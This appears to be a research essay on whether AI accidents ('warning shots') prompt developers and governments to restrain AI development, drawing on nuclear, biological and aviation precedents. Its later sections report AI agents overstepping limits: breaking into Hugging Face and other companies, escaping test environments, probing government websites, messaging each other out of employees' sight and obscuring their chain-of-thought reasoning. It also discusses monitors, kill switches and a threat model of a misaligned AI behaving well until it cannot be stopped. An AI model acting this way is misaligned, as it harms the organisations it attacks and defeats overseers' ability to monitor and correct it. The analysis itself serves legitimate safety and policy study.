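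There is little evidence that the crashes at Palomares and Thule led to this agreement. The account published with the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971) says that the agreement grew out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, where early discussions had shown that both sides worried about accidental war, and it does not mention the crashes. The two sides signed the agreement more than three and a half years after Thule, and it did not limit bomber flights, which were what the Soviet Union had complained about.

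The fear of accidental war also predated the crashes. A 1959 Sandia study warned that one side might mistake an accident for the start of a nuclear war, and McNamara discussed accidental launches in 1963. In a memorandum after Thule, the Soviets asked who could guarantee that an accidental explosion would not set off a chain of irreversible events. That question may have helped the Americans see that Moscow shared their fear, which would have added a little to common knowledge, but no document cited here shows that it had this effect.

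The agreement required neither government to give up much. If an American bomb exploded by accident, the United States would want the Soviet Union to know it was an accident, whether or not the Soviet Union would do the same. The agreement is more like the information-sharing arrangements among AI developers than a joint pause.

### Sverdlovsk and Chernobyl

In early April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme who later moved to the United States, said workers had removed a filter from an exhaust system and nobody had replaced it. Soviet authorities blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

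The explanation was believable because anthrax occurs naturally in livestock in the region, and people can catch it from infected meat. The KGB, the Soviet security service, took away hospital records, but two local pathologists kept notes and tissue samples. Reports of a leak reached the West within a year, and the US government raised its suspicions in March 1980, while members of the Biological Weapons Convention were meeting in Geneva. The treaty had banned such weapons since 1975, but it had no inspection system.

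For the next 12 years, people outside the Soviet Union knew about the deaths but disagreed about the cause. The biologist Matthew Meselson, who had advised the US government on biological weapons, found the meat story plausible after discussing it with Soviet doctors. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, said the military was responsible, and Meselson led a team to the city. The team's paper, "The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979" (1994), showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip that was downwind of the laboratory on one particular day, and that livestock had died further along the same line.

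The Soviet Union secretly continued its weapons programme throughout this period. US officials strongly suspected this, so ignorance alone does not explain the lack of a joint response. They could not prove it to other governments, and a joint response would have required Moscow to admit breaking a treaty. In 1986 the treaty's members agreed to exchange information each year about certain laboratories and unusual outbreaks. Suspicions about Sverdlovsk were among the reasons for this step. However, governments could leave out anything they wanted to hide, and many sent nothing.

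The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant on 26 April 1986 was impossible to hide in the same way, because a cloud of radioactive material was crossing Europe and any government with detectors could measure it. Soviet authorities said nothing publicly at first. Two days later, workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden found radioactive contamination that had not come from their own reactor. Sweden asked Moscow for an explanation, and that evening Soviet television reported the accident.

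The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted two conventions on 26 September, five months after the explosion. One requires countries to notify others quickly about accidents that might send radioactive material across borders, and the other helps them get assistance. The notification convention took effect in October.

Governments acted before they agreed on why the Chernobyl reactor had exploded. In August 1986, Soviet experts told a meeting in Vienna that the main fault lay with the operators, who had broken safety rules during a test. In 1992, INSAG-7, a revised report by an IAEA advisory group, put much more weight on the reactor's design. Inserting the control rods to shut the reactor down could briefly increase its power, an effect Soviet engineers had observed in 1983 at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania. The designers therefore had internal evidence of a dangerous flaw for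 more than two years before the accident, but they had neither corrected it nor made sure that the operators at Chernobyl understood it.

Neighbouring countries wanted earlier warning next time. They could agree on this narrow remedy without settling the cause, because it would be useful whether the operators or the designers were to blame. Rivals might similarly find it easier to agree on reporting than on stopping after an AI accident, because reporting would be useful under more of the possible explanations.

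Much of the speed also came from work begun before the accident. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the IAEA developed voluntary guidelines on emergency assistance and on reporting accidents, published in 1984 and 1985. Like the earthquake scientists Birkland studied, the negotiators had an existing proposal to build on, and they drafted both conventions in about four weeks during the summer of 1986.

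The two accidents differed in more than publicity. Mikhail Gorbachev, in power since 1985, wanted better relations with the West, while the leaders of 1979 were a few months from invading Afghanistan. Chernobyl was a civilian power station, so admitting to the accident was humiliating but did not reveal an illegal weapons programme, as admitting to the Sverdlovsk accident would have. Gorbachev's government might well have been more open about Sverdlovsk, or Brezhnev's might well have obstructed the 1986 conventions. Even under Gorbachev, though, the Soviet government continued to withhold information about Chernobyl's causes and effects.

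The conventions also required little of the countries that joined them. No country had to close a reactor, and the Soviet Union kept running others of the same type after modifying them. Chernobyl's last working reactor ran until 2000. The pair therefore offers fairly good evidence that an accident nobody can hide speeds up agreement on sharing information, but almost none that rivals will give up something they value.

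### The two 737 MAX crashes

A Lion Air flight crashed into the sea off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Both planes were nearly new Boeing 737 MAXs. In each case a faulty sensor reading activated software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to bring it up. Boeing had designed the software to rely on one sensor at a time and had left it out of the pilots' manual.

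Both crashes were front-page news, so publicity cannot explain why regulators responded so differently. The Lion Air crash had several possible explanations. The airline had a poor safety record, its mechanics had worked on the sensor, and another crew had landed the same plane safely the day before despite the same fault. A regulator could conclude that better maintenance or better-prepared pilots would have prevented it. Nine days after the crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to add instructions for handling the problem to their manuals. The planes kept flying while Boeing worked on new software.

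The FAA also had internal evidence that the danger was much larger. In December 2018 its staff estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. That would be a crash every two or three years, which no regulator would normally tolerate. The public learned of the estimate only a year later, at a congressional hearing.

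However, the estimate covered thousands of planes over several decades, and only a few hundred were flying at the time. Officials expected Boeing to have a fix within months and thought pilots who knew about the problem could cope until then. Their reasoning wasn't absurd, but it depended heavily on pilots being able to cope, which the Ethiopian crash soon put in doubt. Other regulators could not challenge the FAA's judgement because they had not seen the estimate.

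China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX the day after the Ethiopian Airlines crash, and European regulators did so a day later. On 12 March the FAA still said it had no basis for grounding the plane. It grounded the plane on 13 March, citing evidence from the crash site and satellite data that showed a flight path similar to that of the Lion Air flight. The whole fleet was on the ground within three days of the crash.

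An invented calculation shows why a second crash could change so many minds at once. Suppose that after the Lion Air crash, a regulator thought there was a 30% chance that the plane's design was the main problem. Suppose also that a similar crash within five months had a 10% chance of happening if the design was the main problem, but only a 0.1% chance if the cause was specific to Lion Air. After the Ethiopian crash, the regulator's estimate would rise to 98% (0.03/0.0307). A regulator that had started at 10% would rise to 92%. The two would nearly agree despite having started with quite different opinions, and each would know that the other had seen the same news.

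In AI, a second accident might have a similar effect if it looked much like the first but involved another developer's model. Other developers would then find it hard to keep blaming Cedar, the company responsible for the imagined hospital failure. If both accidents involved Cedar's models, they could still conclude that only Cedar had a problem.

Each regulator could act without assurances from the others. China protected its own passengers by grounding the plane, even if every other country kept flying it. As more countries grounded it, pressure grew on the rest to explain why their passengers should accept a risk that others would not. Anyone with a flight-tracking app could easily check whether the planes were flying.

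Boeing's main competitor, Airbus, did not use MCAS in its planes, so the crashes gave it no reason to stop production, and airlines that needed planes had few other suppliers. Airbus delivered 863 aircraft in 2019, while Boeing delivered 380. Airbus did nothing improper, but the case is a poor model for AI developers who hope that one company's accident will slow them all. If Airbus had built planes with the same kind of software, regulators could have grounded both companies' planes, and neither company would have had to trust the other to hold back.

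The regulators were less united about when to let the plane return. The FAA cleared it in November 2020 after a 20-month grounding, Europe followed in January 2021 after its own review, and Chinese airlines did not resume flights until 2023. Foreign regulators had traditionally relied on the FAA's approval of American planes, and the crashes made them more reluctant to do so.

### Nuclear testing

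Nuclear testing is the closest of these cases to the AI race, because each power thought its tests gave it an advantage and feared falling behind if it stopped alone. On 1 March 1954, in a test called Castle Bravo, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The yield was 15 megatons instead of the expected six or so, because the bomb's designers had misjudged how one of its ingredients would behave. Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, with 23 men aboard.

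The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American programme, announced that some people had been exposed during a "routine atomic test" and were well. Then the *Lucky Dragon* returned to port, and a Japanese newspaper reported on 16 March that its crew had radiation sickness. The news caused panic in Japan over contaminated tuna, and within weeks the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing. One of the crew died in September.

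After that, everyone knew that fallout could travel a long way, but they disputed how much it harmed people far from a test. The commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, insisted that the tests added little to natural radiation, while critics warned of cancers and genetic damage around the world. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain kept testing for more than four years.

In March 1958 the Soviet Union finished a series of tests and announced that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did too. That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva and concluded that a network of monitoring stations could detect most violations of a ban. The United States and Britain then offered to suspend their tests, and by early November all three countries had stopped. Public fear of fallout, much of it dating from the Bravo test, had put pressure on their leaders. But the completed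 Soviet tests and the scientists' report help explain why they stopped in 1958 rather than 1954.

The moratorium on nuclear testing was informal, with no treaty or agreed inspections. In late 1959 President Eisenhower said that the United States considered itself free to resume testing, though it would give notice first. France, which had never joined, tested its first bomb in February 1960. The Soviet Union ended the pause after two years and ten months, on 1 September 1961, with a series of tests it had clearly been preparing for some time. The United States resumed two weeks later. The moratorium is a reasonable example of an equilibrium in which both sides hold back until one comes to think it has more to gain by testing.

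The Cuban missile crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to war in October 1962, and ten months later they signed the treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and underwater. Many people credit the crisis for the treaty. It frightened both leaders, and in December 1962 the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, offered to allow two or three inspections a year on Soviet territory, which he had earlier refused.

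However, the terms of the Partial Test Ban Treaty predated the Cuban missile crisis. Eisenhower had suggested a ban limited to the atmosphere in 1959. In August 1962, according to the records of the Eighteen Nation Committee on Disarmament, the American delegate Arthur Dean returned to Geneva with President Kennedy's new decisions on a test ban. Later that month the United States and Britain presented a draft that covered the same three environments as the final treaty. The Soviet Union rejected it two months before the crisis.

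The crisis did not bring quick agreement either. Four months later, the two countries were still trading accusations in Geneva, according to Papers Past's *Russia Accuses U.S. Of Spreading Nuclear Arms*. They could not agree on how many inspections a ban on underground tests would need. According to a historical study held by the LBJ Library (2025), they left those tests out of the treaty because they could make no further progress. After signing it, the Soviet Union withdrew its offer of inspections.

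Bravo helped turn fallout into a worldwide political issue, which is probably a large part of why governments concentrated on banning tests that spread it. But Bravo cannot explain why they signed in 1963. The crisis is probably a better explanation for the timing, along with Kennedy's desire to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, Khrushchev's quarrel with China, and heavy fallout from the tests of 1961 and 1962. However, the crisis did not itself give anyone a reason to ban tests in the air and permit them underground.

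The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The fallout that alarmed the public also helped rivals catch each other, since aircraft could collect radioactive debris far from a test site. Instruments outside a country could detect tests in the three banned environments fairly reliably, but could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The governments therefore banned the tests they could check without entering each other's territory.

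The United States and the Soviet Union never tested in the atmosphere again, but both kept testing underground for decades, and the United States carried out most of its roughly 1,000 tests after signing the treaty. The treaty protected people from fallout but did little to slow the development of new weapons. After an accident, AI developers might favor a similar compromise in which they limit public releases, which everyone can see, but continue to train and use more capable models internally.

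### The cases side by side

In the table below, the incentive to hold back is the incentive to take the measure people were considering at the time, such as ending the bomber patrols or grounding the planes.

| Case | Publicity | Agreed cause or meaning | Incentive to hold back | Means of verification | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldsboro, 1961 | Crash public, near-explosion mostly secret | No | Weak while bombers were vital | None agreed | Safer bombs, but patrols continued |
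| Palomares and Thule, 1966 and 1968 | High | Partly | Stronger once missiles could replace the patrols | None agreed | US ended armed patrols alone in 1968 |
| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | Deaths known, source hidden | Not until the 1990s | Weak for the Soviet Union | None | Secret weapons programme continued |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | High | Cause disputed, need for warning agreed | Strong for sharing information | Radiation detectors abroad | Two conventions within five months |
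| Lion Air, 2018 | High | No | Seemed weak to regulators | Flights easy to see | New instructions for pilots |
| Ethiopian Airlines, 2019 | High | Largely | Strong, even for one regulator acting alone | Flights easy to see | Worldwide grounding within three days |
| Castle Bravo to the 1958 moratorium | High | Harm from fallout disputed | Moderate, if the others stopped too | Partial, with no agreed system | Pause after more than four years, which then collapsed |
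| Test ban treaty, 1963 | High | Largely, on fallout | Moderate, as underground tests could continue | Each country's own instruments | Lasting ban on tests above ground and underwater |

Only the two rows on nuclear testing show rivals giving up something valuable on condition that the others did too. Publicity was high in both, but the incentive to hold back was only moderate. The arrangement that lasted let each side check compliance for itself and left it another way to continue testing. The other quick responses, after Thule, Chernobyl and the Ethiopian crash, involved steps that were worth taking even if rivals did nothing, or that required little sacrifice. They are weaker evidence about whether Alder would pause after an accident if it was unsure that Birch would pause too.

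Eight rows are far too few to separate four influences, especially when some tend to change together. When many people can see an accident, investigators can study it too, so publicity and agreement about the cause often rise at the same time. The judgements in the table are also rough, and someone who knows the outcome will tend to describe the incentives in a way that fits it.

The choice of cases matters even more, because they are all famous accidents picked for their differences in publicity or agreed meaning. Goldsboro and Sverdlovsk are on the list only because their secrets eventually came out. If governments or companies have quietly held back after an accident that stayed secret, nobody could have included that case. There are also well-known examples of restraint without an accident. In 1974 a group of leading biologists, including Paul Berg, asked scientists everywhere to postpone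 certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms, because the experiments might create dangerous microbes. Researchers largely complied until scientists agreed on safety rules at a conference at Asilomar in California the following year. The researchers were competing for discoveries, but there were few of them, most worked in universities, and the delay was short.

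## What public AI failures have changed so far

In 2022, there was no clear AI warning shot to study, so people trying to predict the response to one often argued about COVID-19. Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had advised other campaigners in early 2021 to work on biological risks as a practice run for AI. In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022), he concluded that the practice run had failed.

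Soares's test case was gain-of-function research, which alters viruses or bacteria in ways that can make them more contagious or more deadly. He thought this should have been easy to ban, because governments pay for much of it and only a few researchers want it, but campaigners had so far achieved "approximately nothing". AI companies have far more money at stake, and the danger from AI is more abstract. If governments wouldn't coordinate on gain-of-function research after a pandemic that had killed millions of people, Soares didn't expect them to coordinate on AI after a warning shot. He wrote that anyone who expected better needed to explain why sensible advisers would have so much more influence in 2041 than in 2021.

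### Replies to Soares

Some commenters on Soares's LessWrong post thought he had relied too heavily on one case. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that a government can fail at one task and succeed at a harder one, so there was still some hope, perhaps 10%, of a sane response to AI. Kaj Sotala recalled the researcher Anders Sandberg's conclusion that things are easy to ban if nobody really wants them. The end of the American bomber patrols fits this, since missiles had made the bombers less necessary.

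On the Effective Altruism Forum, another reply to Soares's post listed threats that governments had taken seriously, including the Y2K bug, asteroids and terrorism after the 11 September 2001 attacks. A defender of Soares answered that AI was a harder problem than any of these and would require governments to do better than they ever had. The defender saw COVID-19 as a rare chance to find out whether good advisers could get them to do so. But someone who had worked on policy in Britain during the pandemic had found the government surprisingly easy to influence.

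Other critics thought Soares was focusing on the wrong actors. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger hoped that a warning shot would change the behaviour of companies that already worried about AI risk, such as OpenAI and DeepMind. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, expected one to lead to more safety research and to help people inside companies get safety techniques adopted. Thomas Larsen put the chance of a warning shot below 10%, but thought that if one happened, there was an 80% chance people would put more resources into alignment and become more careful about building more capable AI.

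Eli Lifland gave a 75% chance of at least one warning shot, 50% that people worried about AI would have a good plan ready, 35% that they would have enough influence to carry it out, and 5% that the plan would turn a disaster into a good outcome. Multiplied together, these come to about 0.66%, which he considered quite high for a single way of reducing the risk.

COVID-19 has since become a less clear example. Feith (2023), a former State Department official, told Congress that "far too little has changed" in the US approach to gain-of-function research. But in Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024), scientists complained that the review system was already slow and restrictive, and that rules from before the pandemic had discouraged even lower-risk studies. In May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research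 in China and some other countries, and to suspend it elsewhere until there was a new policy. Soares was therefore right about the first five years, but governments did eventually act.

A set of laboratory accidents that killed nobody had a faster effect than COVID-19. In October 2014, a few months after mistakes with anthrax, smallpox and bird flu came to light at federal laboratories, the US government began a three-year pause in funding for some gain-of-function studies. One likely reason for the difference is that the laboratories admitted their mistakes, whereas people still disagree about whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory.

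### The case for expecting a strong response

The LessWrong post *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* treats the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island as a better guide than COVID-19 to how politicians would respond to an AI disaster. A pandemic seems natural, whereas people can blame a reactor accident on the company that runs the plant. Although Three Mile Island did not conclusively kill anyone, the post argues that the regulations that followed made new American reactors too expensive to build. It predicts that if the public could blame a large technology company for millions of deaths, politicians would compete to punish the company rather than move on, though they would also do many foolish things, as they did after the 2001 attacks.

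Three Mile Island is not a clear example either, because American utilities had been cancelling reactors for several years before the accident. People who replied to the post also pointed out that smaller accidents with weaker AI are more likely, and might not provoke the same response. One commenter imagined a nuclear warhead exploding in a city, with some experts blaming an AI system, others blaming hackers, terrorists or poor security, and the public still unsure a year later. The commenter wrote that AI causing a disaster is very different from it quickly becoming common knowledge that AI caused it.

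Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety research group Redwood Research, was similarly sceptical in 2024 about evidence inside a company. He doubted that developers would stop using a model after catching it trying to escape. He thought colleagues could disagree about what the behaviour meant, one incident might not convince people who were not already worried, and the company would lose a lot by giving up the model.

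### Three failures before 2026

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. The chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, told a *New York Times* columnist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife, and it threatened several other users. Microsoft limited conversations to five exchanges but began loosening the limit within days. The writer Gwern Branwen, quoted in a comment on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, took the reaction as a reason to doubt that warning shots would ever work. He called a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation", because people can disagree about whether the same failure is a warning or a minor bug that is easy to patch.

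Rivals treated the behavior of Microsoft's chatbot Sydney as a bug, if they considered it at all. By the end of March, OpenAI had released GPT-4 (the model Microsoft had used to build Sydney), Anthropic had released its first Claude model, and Google had opened its own chatbot to the public. Thousands of people signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training more powerful systems, but no leading developer paused.

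In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler and made antisemitic remarks in public posts on the social network X. The company deleted the posts, apologised and blamed an update that had left Grok following old instructions for about 16 hours. It released a new version, Grok 4, the day after the posts. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI's practices, but they described the problem as one company's carelessness, which gave their own employers no reason to slow down. Within a week, the US Department of Defense had announced contracts worth up to $200 million each for xAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

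Four months later, Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. It estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work. The company banned the accounts, told the victims and published an account of the campaign. China denied involvement. Some security specialists doubted that the AI had done so much, and complained that Anthropic had published too little for others to check. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of trying to scare people into regulating open models out of existence. Within two weeks, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had each released a more capable model.

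None of the three incidents was a strong test of whether rivals would hold back after a warning shot. Sydney and Grok did little lasting harm, and the hacking campaign was a case of misuse because the hackers had directed Claude to attack. The incidents do show how readily companies can interpret a failure in a way that doesn't require them to change their own plans.

### The attack on Hugging Face

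The July 2026 attack by OpenAI's models was harder to dismiss, because nobody had told them to break into a real company. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's employees did not know about the attack for several days. The models also broke into four other services.

Constantin (2026), in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*, reports that Hugging Face asked OpenAI for the agents' full records and $100 million worth of computing power, and that OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July. Without the records, other developers had to choose between interpretations based largely on what OpenAI told them.

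Many of those companies decided that the attack showed the need for more open AI. Hugging Face said it could detect the intrusion only with a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, after a closed model refused to help. Within a week of OpenAI's disclosure, Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and others had signed a letter urging the US government not to ban open-weight models. OpenAI and Google signed later. Dozens of companies then formed an alliance to build open-source AI for cyberdefence. Perrigo interprets the letter and the alliance as attempts to prevent a crackdown.

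Anthropic, which sells closed models, joined neither effort. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he would not support a ban on open models, but he called for the government to test every model above a certain capability level before release. These positions all fitted what the companies already sold or believed, so even if they were sincere, they are weak evidence that the attack had changed anyone's mind.

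Employees responded differently from their companies. A week after OpenAI's disclosure, they published *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition for a slower pace. Aristegui Noticias' *Modelos de OpenAI atacaron a otras cuatro plataformas además de Hugging Face* (2026) reports that several senior managers signed it. In 2022, someone replying to Soares mentioned a prediction market that gave only a 7% chance that a prominent event would make mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028. The petition looks very much like such a change, though some signatories were no doubt worried already.

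### Disclosure spread further than restraint

Rival developers kept training after the attack on Hugging Face, but several revealed failures of their own over the next two months. Most of the details below come from ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety since the attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

| Developer | What its AI did | How the public found out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Attacked Hugging Face and four other services | Hugging Face announced the attack, and OpenAI took responsibility five days later |
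| Anthropic | Broke into three organisations during tests | Anthropic announced it after searching its records |
| Meta | Broke into another company during a test | Meta announced it |
| Google | Broke into three companies during a test in May | Google confirmed it after *The Wall Street Journal* asked |
| OpenAI | Entered an Australian government portal for health statistics on 18 June | Australia's prime minister announced it after speaking to OpenAI's chief executive |
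| OpenAI | Went beyond its instructions on US government websites | OpenAI announced it on the day that Transluce, an outside evaluator, reported a failed attempt to hack one such site |

Google's model broke into three companies two months before the attack on Hugging Face, but outsiders heard nothing until journalists asked. Without that attack, the break-ins might never have become public. Once the attack was widely reported, reporters knew what to ask about, companies knew what to look for in their records, and a company that admitted to a break-in was no longer the only one. A public failure can therefore bring out internal evidence that developers would otherwise have kept to themselves.

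The extra cases should also have made it harder to blame OpenAI alone, but they did so less than the number of companies suggests, because one startup, Irregular, had run the tests for Anthropic, Meta and Google. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reports that, of the models in cases reported by mid-August, only OpenAI's had escaped from a closed test. The others already had access to the internet, deliberately or by mistake. A company could accept every fact in the table and still conclude that the industry needed better test environments or a more careful contractor.

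### OpenAI's first pause

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) describes this as the first time the company had paused any AI development over safety. The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, on the newest models that OpenAI meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold after the two weeks.

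OpenAI cited both the attack and a private test result. Earlier that month, the result had led it to warn that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached a "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI's safety framework had already committed it to pause development at that level. Astra had played no part in the attack, and company representatives told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though the incident had made the work more urgent.

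The test result could therefore have led to a pause even if the attack had stayed secret. But OpenAI's earlier conduct suggests that publicity mattered. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes a company report acknowledging that staff saw models escaping their test environment in late May and let the evaluation continue. *The New York Times* found that two employees had warned executives months before the attack that nobody was monitoring the tests properly. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead quickly so that the models could come out on time, according to a summary quoted in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026).

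OpenAI had evidence of the same kind of failure in May and carried on, then paused part of its training after July. This is about as close as the record comes to a direct comparison of internal evidence and a public failure at one company, but it isn't a fair one because more than the publicity had changed. By July the models had damaged other companies and OpenAI faced demands for compensation, and a few weeks later it also had the worrying result from Astra. The break-in might have prompted some of the same repairs even if Hugging Face had agreed to keep it quiet.

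The pause was expensive but limited. OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring would add about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work. Experts told *Fortune* that the computing for OpenAI's investigation alone had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued during the pause. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that in mid-August the company's researchers were running more experiments per person than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. By early September, OpenAI was releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated as a critical cybersecurity risk.

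When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the pause, he wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards, but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime". No rival seems to have paused its own training at the same time. The partial pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI announced it only when it was over, so even a willing rival may not have had time to match it.

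### OpenAI's second pause

The second pause followed an incident the public could not see. On 20 September, an agent in a training run reached the public internet, which OpenAI had assumed it could not do. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), quoting the company, reports that OpenAI stopped that run and later decided to pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as their use of tools, until it had fixed the weakness and tested the fix.

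*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced the pause a few hours after admitting that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. Readers could easily have thought that this behavior was the reason for the pause. OpenAI itself points to the training run, but it widened the pause only after stopping that run, and may have done so partly because it expected more bad publicity.

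Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the incident. OpenAI explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its frontier training now runs without live internet access and that its strongest models continually test the barriers. A central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The company also requires a safety case (a written argument backed by evidence) and a review before staff can use a research model, and again before release.

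In September, OpenAI acted quickly on the kind of internal evidence it had not acted on in May. The incident was far less harmful than July's, but the pause was broader. The most plausible explanation is that July's public failure changed how the company treated its private ones. After July, OpenAI had monitoring that could catch such an event, staff whose job was to stop the work, and good reason to fear what would happen if outsiders learned it had ignored another warning. OpenAI's decision a few days later to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns fits the same pattern.

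In both pauses, OpenAI was free to continue once it had made repairs. If it was three months ahead of its nearest rival, pausing for 11 days used up about an eighth of that lead. It accepted the loss without any assurance from competitors, which can happen in an assurance game when the loss from pausing alone is small. But a company that will pause alone for 11 days may still refuse to do so for a year, and OpenAI's leaders said this longer kind of restraint would need coordination.

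Governments have done less than companies. Condon reports that Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed in September to share information on AI dangers and coordinate on safety. Trump later said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because its critics wanted to stop it while it was ahead of China. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on Congressman Ted Lieu's website, reports that lawmakers in Congress were working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill by August. On this evidence, Soares was largely right about the American government, and Hubinger and Shah were partly right that companies would respond more. Larsen thought a warning shot was unlikely, but his guess about what would follow one has been fairly accurate about safety work and less accurate about slowing down.

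### Do people get used to small failures?

According to *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, an effective warning shot comes early enough to act on, makes a strong impression, and is sudden and unexpected. A series of small failures may have none of these qualities. People adjust to each one, so after enough break-ins, an AI hacking a company may seem as ordinary as a data leak.

There is good evidence that near misses can make people complacent. The psychologists Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found in 2008 that people who knew a similar risk had turned out well by luck were more willing to take such a risk. Large organisations can make the same mistake. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how NASA's engineers found that hot gas had damaged the seals on the space shuttle's boosters on several flights. Each time the shuttle returned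 safely, the damage seemed more acceptable, until a seal failed in January 1986 and killed seven astronauts.

OpenAI's two pauses are evidence in the other direction, since the company responded more broadly to the smaller incident. Dillon and Tinsley's later work with Matthew Cronin may explain why responses differ. People became more careful when a near miss reminded them how close the harm had been, and less careful when it seemed to show that the system was resilient. A developer whose monitoring catches an escaping agent could draw either conclusion.

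Later failures can also be informative without being shocking. If one developer's agents break into another company, rivals may blame that developer, but a fault at one developer can't explain break-ins by the agents of four. The fourth report may get less attention than the first but do more to show what caused the first break-in, as long as people still read it.

### Would a dangerous system give any warning?

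An AI system that wanted to avoid correction and was capable enough to plan would have a reason to behave well until no one could stop it. Kokotajlo expected few warning shots partly for this reason. People who rely on warning shots could therefore be waiting for evidence that only systems that plan poorly would give.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has provided some of the best recent evidence for this worry. Developers often look for misbehaviour by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes as it works. Kahn reports that Pachocki warned this method is becoming less reliable, because advanced models can manipulate what they write and can sometimes complete long tasks without writing any reasoning. Forlini reports that, before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents had worked together for months by leaving each other messages that employees did not know about.

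Some warnings have already come. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that a sudden jump from apparent safety to disaster now looks less likely than once assumed, because AI has turned out to be very good at some things and poor at others. For example, the models that attacked Hugging Face were skilled enough to break into a company but not to avoid discovery. In principle, many partly capable systems could fail visibly before a fully capable one appears.

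People know only about the failures that somebody noticed, so a quiet period is hard to interpret. Suppose a developer considers three possibilities for the most capable AI systems, and then a year passes without a visible failure.

| Possibility | Probability before | Chance of a quiet year | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned, and bad at hiding it | 30% | 20% | 8% |
| Misaligned, and good at hiding it | 20% | 90% | 25% |
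| Not misaligned | 50% | 95% | 66% |

The quiet year lowers the overall chance of misalignment from 50% to about 34%, so the developer is right to feel somewhat reassured. But it raises the chance of the more dangerous kind from 20% to 25%. A developer that slowed down only after visible failures would relax when the failures it most needed to catch had become more likely. In such a case, only good internal tests could warn it.

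### Could alarm speed up the race?

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The United States responded by spending more. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* notes that the National Science Foundation's annual budget had tripled by 1959. Most Americans already knew that Soviet science was advancing, but Sputnik convinced them that it mattered. An AI accident could similarly convince governments that AI is powerful and that they must not let a rival have more of it.

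Some reactions in 2026 fit this fear. Trump answered calls for a slowdown by pointing to the American lead over China. The companies in Nvidia's alliance wanted to make defenders' AI more capable rather than make attackers' AI less capable. Even Pachocki, who hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common, wrote that the best argument for quickly training much smarter models was the need to build defences. If each company thinks this way, an attack by one AI gives them all a reason to build more capable AI.

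Sputnik is an imperfect comparison, though, because it was a rival's success. The attack on Hugging Face showed that OpenAI's models were capable, but also that OpenAI could not control them, and a competitor would gain little by copying that lack of control. Trump opposed slowing down for reasons that did not depend on the attack, and the alliance's members were already committed to open models. So it is hard to identify anyone who sped up because of the accidents, whereas OpenAI halted some training at least partly because of them.

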